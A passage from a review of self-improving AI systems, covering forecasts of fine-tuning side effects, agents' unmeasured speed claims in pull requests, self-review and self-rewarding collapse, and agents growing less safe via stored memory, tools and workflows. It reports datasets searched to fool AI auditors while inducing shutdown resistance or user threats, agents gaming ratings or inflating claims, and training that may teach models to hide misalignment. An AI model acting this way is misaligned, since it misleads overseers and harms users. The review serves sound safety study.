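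The way α was chosen also makes the results look better than they would be in practice. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer with a new dataset has no outcome to compare the values against. For Reagan, for example, the prediction fell from around 20% at α = 2 to at most 11.6% at α = 3, where the model's text began to break down into repetition.

The method is attractive because it takes less compute than training. On one A100 GPU, a prediction for Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds, while training took 2,519 seconds on the panda data and 1,708 on the New York data. For the Reagan bias, as few as four training examples were enough to show the upward trend. However, the method needs access to a model's internal activations, so outside developers cannot use it on proprietary models. It also needs test questions about the relevant behaviour, so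 a developer who doesn't ask about favourite animals will miss the preference for pandas.

### Side effects that auditors miss

Ye and colleagues set a harder test, in which a model reads a dataset and lists the changes it expects without a hint. To get enough cases, they searched for datasets that look ordinary but have surprising effects. In one of their four search methods, a language model wrote and revised descriptions of datasets over 40 generations. The search favoured descriptions whose datasets increased a chosen behaviour in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, while looking harmless to AI judges. Different, stronger judges then re-scored the candidates, and 6,575 of 9,119 passed. Each of these datasets has about 150 examples and increases one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user.

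One of these datasets contains helpful answers to everyday questions, such as how to stretch a rotisserie chicken over two dinners, what to use instead of cumin in taco meat, and how to explain carrying the one in 15 + 7 to a child. After training on it, the small model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could "definitely drive home". It also suggested a makeshift bar in the back seat for a night out with friends. Of its answers to 80 test prompts, 27 showed at least some sign of encouraging drunk driving. Three versions of GPT-5.6 had each read the dataset and chosen a likely side effect from the list of eight, and all three were wrong.

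All three missed the target behaviour for 20% of the datasets in the whole collection. In the open-ended version, Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and listed up to four expected changes. A separate call to the same model compared the list with the definition of the target behaviour and with what the trained model had written. It found no match for 19% of the datasets, a weak or ambiguous match for 25%, a partial match for 37% and a full match for 19%.

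These figures don't show how often a reviewer would miss side effects in ordinary training data, because the search was designed to favour datasets that fool AI judges, which raises the miss rate. The test also cannot measure false alarms, since every dataset in the collection has a side effect.

Some wrong answers named a behaviour that the dataset did raise, though it wasn't the target. In a follow-up on 540 datasets from an extended collection, 96% of those that reproduced their target behaviour also raised at least one other, with an average of four others. When naming any behaviour that a dataset really raised counted as correct, the share of datasets that all three multiple-choice auditors missed fell from 44% to 28%, and the share with no match at all in the open-ended version fell from 9% to 2%. Auditors can thus often name something that will change, but a developer who wants to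 know everything that will change needs much more than one correct guess.

People predicted side effects less accurately than models did. Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers to choose the side effects of 64 datasets from the list of eight. When any behaviour that a dataset increased counted as correct, the researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, though part of its lead came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets induced. When only the target behaviour counted, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Having a person read the data is therefore a weak safeguard against these side effects.

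### Forecasting before training or testing afterwards

The best argument for forecasting is that it can prevent a bad model from being trained. Chen, Lee and colleagues point out that the usual alternative is to train the model, find the fault and then do more safety training. Repeating this can fit the model to the tests that exposed the fault, and may train it to hide its misalignment. They consider early warning especially important where AI systems run their own fine-tuning experiments without a person to catch a misaligned model.

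Forecasting takes little work once the forecaster exists, but building one requires many measured outcomes. The regression in *Alignment Forecasting* was fitted to results from 154 combinations of model and dataset, each requiring a training run and a test. As with predicted gains, a false alarm goes undetected because nobody trains on the rejected dataset, and a missed side effect is found only if somebody tests the trained model.

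The case for testing rests on examples like the cooking dataset, where the trained model's responses revealed a problem that the auditors had not found from anything they read. Testing requires a full training run plus the evaluation, and by then the misaligned model exists. It also finds only the behavior that the test questions bring out. The researchers discovered the drunk-driving advice because they had written 80 prompts to look for it. Open-ended audits examine a wider range of behavior, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites models that pass standard evaluations and still misbehave when a particular context triggers them.

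Even a measured side effect can be uncertain. When Ye and colleagues trained again on the 540 datasets, only 66% still met the standard for their target behaviour. Many of the effects are small, so one test result doesn't prove that a dataset is safe or that it will cause harm again.

Reviewing the training data and testing the model can both miss a side effect if they cover only the latest dataset. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) shows that training on documents can link two behaviours without any visible change, so that later fine-tuning on one also brings out the other. A test after the first stage finds nothing wrong, and a reviewer who reads only the second-stage data has no reason to expect the extra behaviour. The reviewer would need to know what the model had trained on before to predict the effect, and the developer would have to repeat the tests after every later round of training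 to detect it.

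## How predicted effects come to be accepted without measurement

Models' forecasts are wrong often enough to be worth checking against outcomes, but often nobody checks them. The best-documented case is the pull request, a proposed change to a software project that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. Coding agents now open many pull requests that claim to make software faster. In these requests, the agent is changing other people's code in ordinary software projects, not taking part in a self-improvement loop. But such a request resembles a predictive review, because it includes a prediction of what a change will do and someone must decide whether to accept it. Claims about speed are useful for finding out whether anyone measures outcomes because, as Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Merged, Not Measured*, a passing test cannot show that a change made the code faster.

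### The evidence that agents offer

*How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study, examined 280 requests by agents and 77 by people for any validation of the claimed gain. Benchmarks, profiles (records of where a program spends its time), informal reports of local testing, and arguments from the code, such as that a new algorithm needs fewer steps, all counted as validation. By this broad standard, 45.7% of the agents' requests and 63.6% of the people's included validation.

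Agents also relied more on reasoning about the code, which made up 67.2% of their validation, compared with 44.9% for people. Benchmarks made up 25% of validation for agents and 49% for people. Overall, about one in nine agent pull requests reported a benchmark, compared with almost one in three from people. One agent claimed a 7,400-fold speed-up without supplying any benchmark code. The comparison between agents and people is rough because the human sample was small and came from more popular projects.

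A larger study by Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, corrected both problems. It compared 1,130 requests by agents with 1,130 by people, from the same set of projects and matched by week up to June 2026. Overall validation rates were similar, at 82.3% for agents and 80.6% for people. Agents still relied more on reasoning than people did, but benchmarks rose from 31.6% of agents' validation in the second quarter of 2025 to 60.1% a year later, close to the 58.7% for people.

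The increase from 45.7% to 82.3% probably overstates how much agents improved. The pilot's requests date from the first half of the period covered by the larger study, which found validation in 69.5% of agent requests from that half. The two studies also drew different samples and labelled them differently. In the larger one, three language models voted on whether a request contained validation, and some of them counted a statement of the expected improvement as validation, so a request that only predicted an improvement could be labelled as validated.

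A reported benchmark also does not prove that the gain is real. The researchers did not re-run any benchmarks, and they note that agents may have learned to imitate the form of a benchmark report. Only about half of the requests with validation, from agents and people alike, gave any performance figure. Even fewer reported drawbacks. Caching, for example, usually saves time by using more memory, but of 96 caching and buffering requests that reported a gain in speed, throughput or data transfer, only 17 also reported higher memory use.

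### Running the code to check the claims

*Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,343 agent requests that claimed to improve the performance of Python code. Of these, 57.3% offered only reasoning or no evidence. In the larger study, a similar share of agent requests, about 60%, had no test, benchmark or profile. That study's 82.3% validation rate is high because it counts reasoning as validation. Only 31.4% of the requests in *Below the Stopwatch* stated the size of the expected gain, so most gave no number to compare with a later measurement.

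The researchers then measured 82 of the changes. They began with the 1,030 requests that claimed a mechanism detectable in the operating system or processor. After removing requests that were no longer available or did not change Python code, they put the remaining 949 in random order and took the first 150. A coding agent that could see the code but not the claim tried to write a program to exercise each change, and succeeded for 91. The researchers excluded nine of these, mostly because the change was outside Python or outside the code that the program ran. The 150 requests were chosen at random, but the final 82 leave out many changes that are hard to test, such as those needing an external service or a graphics processor. The sample also wasn't restricted to merged requests.

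Each version ran ten times. A change counted as a speedup if it cut the median running time by at least 5% and every run of the new version was faster than every run of the old one. By this standard, 32 changes made the code faster, 28 had no clear effect and 22 made it slower. In 42 cases, the program's output also changed.

Most requests also explain why the code will be faster. If a change reads a file once instead of 2,000 times, for instance, the program should make fewer read calls to the operating system. Sehgal and colleagues checked for such signs, and the results differed sharply:

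| Stated mechanism | Faster | No clear change | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 28 | 3 | 3 |
| Absent | 4 | 25 | 19 |

Changes were faster in 82% of the cases where the mechanism was present and 8% of the cases where it was absent. Part of this difference comes from the method, which for several mechanisms treats a drop in processor instructions as a sign that the mechanism is present, although almost any speed-up reduces that number. Records of operating-system activity alone confirmed the mechanism in 20 cases, and 14 of those were faster, compared with 18 of the other 62. The difference is still large, but a reviewer who only reads the change can't use it, because checking whether the mechanism is present requires running the code.

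One of the slower changes made a program called iPhotron use pre-generated thumbnails, which sounds like less work, but the program ran 11 times slower in the test. This was probably because it repeatedly listed the contents of the thumbnail folder, as directory-listing calls rose from 294 to 12,294. However, the test had placed 500 unrelated files in that folder, and a user with fewer such files might see a different result. Sehgal and colleagues caution that programs written by an agent may not reflect real use, so the 22 slower changes would not necessarily be slower for every user.

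Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 performance fixes that maintainers had merged. Of these, 18 met their standard for delivering the claimed gain, 3 improved performance by less than claimed, and 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. All 30 had changed a test, so they may not represent merged fixes in general. The researchers also re-ran 23 rejected fixes whose requests had reported a measurement, and only 6 of the claims held up. This second test was a pilot with three runs per version, mostly on workloads that agents had built, so the two success rates are not comparable. It does suggest that a measurement reported in a request may be no more reliable than an argument.

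### When a model reviews its own code

In a self-training loop, a model can take the maintainer's place. A survey by Pu and colleagues cites an experiment from *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) in which model-generated numerical review scores became more favourable as the code got worse.

Song and colleagues put four small code models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, through five rounds of self-training. In each round, the model wrote programs for a fixed pool of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model on the selection for 3,000 steps. They compared three kinds of filter:

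- No review: every program goes into the training data.
- External review: a program must compile, or must meet fixed limits on length and repetition.
- Self-review: the model scores 20,000 of its own programs, and the best-scoring quarter goes into the training data. One version of the score measures how predictable the model finds the code. Another measures how strongly the model favours the word "good" over "bad" when judging it.

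The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a test of short Python programs, before training and after the fifth round. For external review and self-review, it shows whichever version ended with the higher score.

| Model | Before | No review | External review | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
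| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got worse under every filter. Under the good-or-bad version of self-review, the scores rose while the share of correct answers fell, so someone watching only the scores would have thought the code was improving. Even so, self-review finished ahead of external review for three of the four models on HumanEval+. On a second test, MBPP+, two models did best with no review.

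The programs it selected show most clearly that self-review had stopped working. By the fifth round, 32.0% of the programs that passed Qwen2.5-Coder's self-review ran properly, compared with 33.4% when the model trained on everything it wrote and 89.8% with the compilation check. Self-review always kept the top-scoring quarter, so rising scores did not let more code through. With a fixed passing score, the loop would have accepted more and more programs.

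Song and colleagues prove that a self-review can become equivalent to no review. For a given task, let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) the probability that the reviewer accepts it. The accepted programs then have the distribution

q(c) = p(c) r(c) / Σ p(c′) r(c′)

where the sum runs over all the programs the model might write. If the reviewer gives all of them the same acceptance probability, r cancels out and q equals p. The model then trains on the same distribution as it would without a reviewer.

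A second result gives a condition under which model review would be adequate. Suppose that a model's acceptance probabilities never differ by more than ε from those of a fixed outside reviewer, who accepts at least a share z of the model's code on every task. If ε is smaller than z, the distributions of programs accepted by the model and by the reviewer differ by at most 2ε/z, on a scale from 0 to 2. With ε = 0.05 and z = 0.5, the limit is 0.2. A developer can estimate ε only by comparing the model's verdicts with the outside reviewer's, and would have to repeat the comparison as the model changes.

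By contrast, another theoretical paper, *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, derives error bounds under which a model that filters its output by its own confidence avoids collapse, even without real data. In these experiments, however, self-review did not stop the decline.

### Why predictions go unchecked

Cost is the most obvious reason that predicted effects go unmeasured, as the price of testing the Darwin Gödel Machine showed. Performance is also hard to measure well. Qi and colleagues cite a study of ten Java and Go projects whose performance tests took between 11 minutes and 8.75 hours, with results that could vary by 50% or more. But cost cannot explain every unchecked claim, since the agent that Sehgal and colleagues used to build and test the code cost about $0.37 per request. Measurement can also improve an agent's work. In another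 study that Qi and colleagues cite, an agent's success rate on 81 performance bugs rose from 3% to 20% when it benchmarked its own fixes.

The decision also tends to come before the outcome. In the pilot study, the median time to merge for agents' merged requests was about two minutes, which leaves little time to run anything. In the larger study, the median was five hours, which is enough time to run many benchmarks but not to observe a week of real use. In self-training, a reviewer who must approve a dataset before training starts can't measure the outcome, because the new model doesn't exist yet.

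When the results do arrive, they may not show which prediction was wrong. One request that Sehgal and colleagues tested was supposed to stop the program from waiting for network operations to finish and make it reuse its connections. The program did spend less time waiting, but it opened as many connections as before and took 1.47 times as long to run. Measuring the request as a whole reveals the slowdown but not its cause. Pu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in self-improving systems, where a gain may come from extra computation or from another change made at the same time. If a loop installs five changes, each predicted to add two points, and the score rises by four, nobody can tell which predictions were right without testing the changes separately.

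Often nobody is responsible for checking whether a predicted effect occurred. Qi and colleagues describe a pull request to Cal.com, a scheduling application, in which an agent reported cutting a calculation from 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Within three minutes, a maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new performance test. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after the agent opened it. Neither reported repeating the measurement. Authors and reviewers have little reason to revisit a merged pull request's claims unless something breaks, and the absence of a predicted gain doesn't break anything.

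Measuring may not help a request get accepted. Qi and colleagues found that maintainers were no more likely to merge fixes that came with any kind of test. Acceptance depended much more on history, rising from 31–37% to 70% with the agent's track record in a project, and from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent requests that the project had merged. A good record is a sensible reason to trust an agent, but if earlier merges also went unmeasured, the record mostly shows that people accepted its work. Trust can also lead human reviewers to look less closely over time.

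In a self-improvement loop, the same model may write a change and review it, and so make the same mistake in both roles. Its approval then looks like a second opinion, which makes measuring the change's effect seem less necessary.

### When reasoning is enough

Some changes don't need to be measured. A proof that two pieces of code always give the same output is better evidence than any number of test runs, if it covers the property claimed. But proving that a new algorithm takes fewer steps on large inputs does not prove that the program will run faster on the inputs its users have. In tests by Sehgal and colleagues, the stated mechanism was present in 34 changes, but six of these brought no clear speed-up, and three of those six made the code slower.

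The effect of a simple clean-up, such as deleting duplicate work, is often clear from the code, and people seem to take this into account. In the larger study by Peng and colleagues, people reported validation for 73.5% of such clean-ups and 82.8% of other performance changes. Agents reported it for 83.0% of clean-ups and 81.7% of other changes, which suggests that they did not adjust their evidence to the kind of change.

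Accepting a change on reasoning alone is also defensible if the change is easy to undo and a mistake would do little harm in the meantime. Deleting a line from an agent's prompt takes seconds, but undoing a training run means going back to an earlier model and losing whatever later rounds added. Being able to undo a change easily helps only if someone would notice that it had failed, so someone still has to check the outcome.

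## How errors persist and compound over rounds

An error persists if it stays in the system until somebody finds and removes it, and it compounds if it also causes further errors. Suppose a loop adds a line to a coding agent's prompt telling it to run a test suite that covers only half of the code. Every later version of the agent inherits the line, so the error persists. If later rounds train the model on patches that passed this suite, the model also learns from faulty patches, and deleting the line no longer undoes the damage.

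### A simple model of accumulating errors

A short formula shows why the difference matters. It is an illustration, not a description of any measured system:

errors next round = (1 + g − d) × errors now + a

Here a is the number of new errors the loop accepts each round, d is the share of existing errors found and removed each round, and g is the number of new errors each existing error causes per round. If d is larger than g, the number of errors levels off at a / (d − g). Otherwise it grows without limit. In the table, the loop starts with zero errors and a is 5.

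| Removed (d) | Caused (g) | After 10 rounds | After 50 | After 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 22 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2% | 0 | 46 | 159 | 217 | 250 |
| 2% | 1% | 48 | 197 | 317 | 500 |
| 2% | 3% | 52 | 322 | 852 | No limit |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 250 | 500 | No limit |

The first two rows have the same acceptance rule, but finding errors ten times as often reduces the long-run number of errors from 250 to 25. The loop in the bottom row never checks outcomes, so its errors accumulate even though none of them causes another.

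After ten rounds, the four lower rows have similar error counts, from 46 to 52, but only two of those counts will level off. A short trial of a self-improving system is therefore weak evidence of whether its errors will level off.

Real errors differ in size, and *g* and *d* can change as a system grows. Measuring every change doesn't reduce *a* to zero, because noisy scores still let some harmful changes through. A series of individually approved updates can also add up to a serious decline. Experiments on self-improving systems show where new, lasting and compounding errors come from, but they don't give values for the formula.

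### Judges that reward confident mistakes

Errors compound easily when a model's own answers determine what it learns next. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning in which a model sets its own rewards. In one common version, which uses no answer key, the model answers each question several times, and every answer that agrees with the majority earns a reward of 1.

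Suppose a model attempts the same sum ten times. Eight attempts give the same wrong number, one gives the correct number and one gives some other number. The eight matching answers each earn a reward of 1 because they match the majority, and the correct answer earns nothing. Training then makes the wrong number more likely, which increases its majority in the next round.

Tan and colleagues measure the error in the rewards as the average gap between the reward given and the reward deserved. This error is 0.9 in the example, on a scale from 0 to 1, but would be 0 if the eight matching answers had been correct. Another version rewards each answer in proportion to how often it appears, which lowers the error only to 0.74.

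The researchers tested how reward errors harm training by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic problems with known answers and corrupting the rewards in controlled ways. Larger reward errors lowered the model's final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Tying the rewards more closely to the model's current answers helped when the majority answer was right but reinforced the model's mistakes when it was wrong.

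The researchers then ran real self-rewarding methods on the same problems. Reward errors grew during training and shifted towards rewarding wrong answers. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of problem, but the mechanism can arise wherever a model's confidence is used in place of a check on correctness. *DE-Venus* (2026), which describes a training framework with several confidence-based rewards, also warns that an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors.

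As a remedy, Tan and colleagues train several models on different parts of the question set and base the rewards on their pooled answers. This improved results by 6.2% over the best method with a single self-rewarding model, and came within 3.6% of training with correct answers. Pooling helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If they all make the same mistake, the pooled answer will still be wrong.

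### Stored experience and weakened safety

An agent that keeps notes on past work can accumulate errors without any retraining. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that agents became less safe as they updated themselves, whether they changed their memory, tools, workflow or weights.

In one memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a benchmark of ordinary software issues for three rounds and stored strategies drawn from its attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of them without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

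Another experiment followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its responses to ten test queries stayed stable until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, so one rewarded mistake became a rule for later decisions, although ten queries are a small test.

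The researchers also wrote 40 cases by hand in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and feedback. Leading models often copied past actions that had earned good feedback, even when they were wrong for the new case. In one case, a medical agent offered reassurance and deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Without the stored records, none of the models behaved unsafely. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the average rate of unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%.

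Tools can carry a mistake from one task to another. In 25 tests, an agent first created a tool for a harmless task and later met a similar task with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, the agent handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In about half of these failures, the tool itself was vulnerable. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks, so testing each tool when the agent creates it would miss many of the failures.

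The workflow experiment shows that a change can look harmless on inspection and still make an agent less safe. An automatic search spent 20 rounds improving an agent's procedure for writing code. The winning procedure made three independent attempts and combined them. The combining step preferred more detailed answers, and for a malicious request the more detailed answer was often the more harmful one. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

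Safety declined more gradually during self-training. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model writes coding problems and then learns by solving them. All the models did worse on safety tests than before the training, as did a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on planning tasks in generated environments. When the researchers repeated the Absolute Zero training and measured safety every ten steps, safety declined over 200 steps, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. These before-and-after comparisons don't show whether the self-generated data caused the decline or whether further training on other data would have had the same effect.

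Additional safety training undid only part of the damage in one Absolute Zero model, raising its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined memory and tools with newer models and concluded that safety reminders in the prompt give only superficial protection. However, the same report found that the experience an agent accumulates on Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, may not make it less safe.

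### Code that agents keep extending

Some damage is too small to count as an error when it first appears. A function with one special case too many still works, but the next change to it is harder to get right. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested how this damage builds up by giving agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and its own code from the previous stage, but not the tests.

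One problem starts with a program that searches Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version has to rewrite much of it in the second stage and again in the fifth.

The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function f a mass

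mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is the function's cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through it, and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines has a mass of 160. If the rest of the program has a mass of 240 and consists of simple functions, erosion is 40%.

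Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and it got worse faster. The comparison is rough because a benchmark stage differs from a commit in a real project.

No model solved all the stages of any problem. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed every test of the new features at 28.1% of the stages, but passed both those tests and all the tests from earlier stages at 14.8%. So at almost half of the stages where its new work was correct, something required earlier did not work. Across the models, the pass rate on core features fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as the problems went on, and the cost per stage more than doubled. Later stages may be harder, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of this decline came from the deteriorating code.

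Asking agents to write cleaner code improved the initial code, reducing verbosity by up to about a third, but did not slow the decline in code quality. It also raised the average cost per stage by 12.1% and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points. If quality falls at the same rate from a better start, the instructions only delay the problem.

Roy (2026), in *The Kitchen Loop*, reports a more favourable result from a loop that ran on two production systems for seven weeks. In each round, an agent used the product as a customer would, reported what failed and fixed it, and other models then reviewed the change. Over more than 285 rounds and 1,094 merged changes, the loop's own tests found no regressions. Roy, the sole author, reports on his own system, and tests can find only the regressions they cover. Still, the loop checked behaviour against outside evidence and paused when quality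 fell. In one case, 38 ordinary tests passed while the feature failed completely, so ordinary tests alone would not have been enough.

Roy also cites evidence that messy code slows later work. Projects that adopted the coding assistant Cursor added 281% more lines in the first month, but the increase had disappeared by the third. Their code became 42% more complex on one measure, and each doubling of complexity cut later development speed by about 64.5%.

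### Self-review without new information

A model gets no new evidence about whether its work is correct by rereading it, so errors may persist in a loop even if the model keeps looking for them. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested this on 144 sequences of revisions covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Chen and colleagues report that the study found a fall in new information, but the fall was in edit distance, a measure of how much the text changed from one round to the next.

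The amount each model changed its answers per round fell by 84% for Claude 3 Haiku, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed flat or fell slightly, so the models were converging on their existing mistakes rather than on correct answers.

DeVilling added a single outside check, such as one calculation, to half of the sequences, and this raised the amount of change per round by 28%. The increase does not show that the answers became more accurate. Only 9 of the 24 GPT-4o-mini sequences without a check met DeVilling's main criterion for having levelled off. The study is a preprint by one author on small models from 2024.

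*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites experiments in which models without outside feedback could not reliably correct their reasoning and often did worse after revising it. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation in which revision improved fluency, style and terminology more consistently than faithfulness to the original. They also cite work suggesting that self-correction remains somewhat useful when a model can check its answer against explicit requirements, such as a word limit.

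### Must training on self-generated data make a model worse?

Researchers disagree about whether errors must accumulate when models train on model-written text. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of the original data and then degenerate. Researchers call this model collapse.

Rare material can disappear when each model trains on its predecessor's output. Suppose one document in 1,000 covers an unusual subject. Each new model trains only on 1,000 documents written by its predecessor and reproduces subjects in the proportions it sees. A given sample has a 37% chance of containing no document on the unusual subject. Once that happens, no later model can recover the subject.

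The thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) explains why such losses compound. Each generation's sampling error depends on the spread of the previous generation's data, which already contains errors. For one family of distributions, the thesis proves that after T generations the average distance from the original data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 1 − exp(−cT²), where c depends on the data and the sample size. As long as this lower limit is small, doubling the number of generations roughly quadruples it.

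Pessimists argue that even a little synthetic data can do harm. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that making just 0.1% of the training data synthetic can stop further data from improving a model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable without real data and nearly impossible to reverse.

The main objection is that these results often assume that synthetic data replaces real data, which developers can avoid. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models do not collapse if each generation keeps the original data and adds synthetic data to it. In the example of the unusual subject, the original documents would remain in every training set, so later models could still learn about it. The thesis likewise finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves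 that, in a mathematical model of repeated training, errors stay within a fixed range if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold.

Keeping 1% real data can prevent collapse, yet 0.1% synthetic data can cause it. These findings seem to conflict partly because researchers mean different things by "collapse". Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that the term has no widely agreed formal definition. The thesis and *Preventing Model Collapse* examine whether errors grow without limit, while the 0.1% result concerns whether more data still helps. Keeping real data may therefore stop errors from growing without limit but still not allow the model to keep improving.

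Chen and colleagues conclude that fully closed loops degrade, but that no practical system needs to be fully closed. We don't know how much outside information is enough to prevent degradation. A self-improving system can get that information from real data or from a verifier that rejects bad examples.

### How good a verifier has to be

Yi and colleagues studied retraining with an imperfect verifier outside the model. In one experiment, they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The images degraded severely without a filter, but when an outside verifier removed the poor ones, the generator's images became sharp enough to look comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

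Their theory predicts that such gains will eventually stop. It uses linear regression, in which a model learns the coefficients that relate inputs to an output. The verifier accepts a synthetic example if its output is close enough to the verifier's own prediction. Repeated retraining then moves the model's coefficients towards the verifier's.

Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 10 but the verifier's estimate is 11. A model that starts at 14 will move towards 11 and reduce its error from 4 to 1. A model that starts at 10.2 will also move towards 11, but its error will grow from 0.2 to 1. The same verifier can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. This is a particular problem for a self-improving system, because a verifier that was good enough at the start may hold the system back later.

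*Grounded Scaling* (2026) similarly argues that a verifier changes what a language model converges on more than it eliminates collapse. The model imitates the verifier instead of itself, including the verifier's mistakes. The paper presents this as an improvement because developers can measure those mistakes on held-out cases chosen to expose them. A narrow check may also accurately measure the wrong property. Song and colleagues trained code models on their own programs, keeping only those that compiled, but the models still became worse at solving problems.

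Checking each answer also doesn't assess which questions the system practises on, so a system can solve every problem correctly and still learn little. In self-play, a model writes problems for itself or another model to solve. Chen and colleagues report cases in which the problem-writer settled on a narrow range of problems that earned rewards, which left the solver with little new to learn.

In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (October 2026), Sheen and Zhou asked how strict a verifier should be if it makes no mistakes. Their paper also uses linear regression. The model generates answers with random variation of size σ, and the verifier accepts answers within a distance δ of the true value.

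Random variation in the model's answers is useful because some of them are closer to the truth than the model's best estimate, and the verifier can pick those out. Without variation, the verifier mostly selects questions that the model already answers well, so training on them teaches the model little. Too much variation makes predictions worse again.

When δ is well below σ and training updates all of the model's coefficients, the squared error inherited from the original model shrinks roughly in proportion to (δ/σ)⁴. Halving δ, which makes the verifier twice as strict, cuts this inherited error by a factor of about 16. It also discards more examples, about half of those previously accepted if σ is large compared with the model's original error. The result holds only if enough examples remain. With a sufficiently strict verifier, each round shrinks the original error by a constant factor.

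A stricter verifier can make predictions worse when training updates only some of the coefficients. This setup is a simplified version of fine-tuning part of a language model, as is common. Errors in the fixed coefficients remain and affect which examples pass. As the verifier becomes stricter, the prediction error first falls, then rises because too few examples are left to average out the noise.

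Both theories use linear regression, so their exact rates may not carry over to language models. They also make different assumptions about the verifier. Strictness helps in Sheen and Zhou's analysis partly because their verifier knows the true answers. In Yi and colleagues' analysis, the verifier can be biased, and making it stricter changes how fast the model converges on the verifier's errors but not where it ends up.

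## Recording a prediction with each change and checking it later

One way to detect a failed change is to have the editing model record what each change should do, then compare that prediction with the next set of results. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a loop around this comparison in *Agentic Harness Engineering*.

Their system improves a coding agent's harness while the model, GPT-5.4, stays fixed. It tests the agent on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks such as recovering a damaged database or setting up a web server. The starting harness has only a short prompt and one tool, which runs shell commands. The researchers kept it this small so that any gain would have to come from the loop's changes.

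### One round of the loop

Each round has six steps:

1. Run. The coding agent attempts every task twice with the current harness.
2. Compare. The loop compares the results with those of the previous round and with the predictions recorded for the latest changes.
3. Roll back. The loop removes changes that failed this check.
4. Diagnose. A second agent reads the logs and writes a report on each task, with a summary of the whole benchmark.
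5. Edit. A third agent reads the reports and the verdicts on earlier changes, edits the harness, and records a prediction for each new change.
6. Save. The loop stores the new version, which it will test in the next round.

All three agents use GPT-5.4. The harness has seven kinds of component, including the prompt, tools, long-term memory and middleware, which is code that runs between the agent's steps. Each component has its own files, and the editing agent saves each change separately in the version history, so the loop can undo one change without undoing the others.

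The predictions go into a file called the change manifest. Before editing anything, the agent must have evidence from failed tasks, a cause, a fix aimed at that cause, and a prediction of the effect. The manifest entry then records:

- what the agent changed and why, and in which files;
- the kind of failure that the change addresses;
- the tasks that it should fix;
- the tasks that it might break;
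- the kind of component it edits, and why that kind suits the problem.

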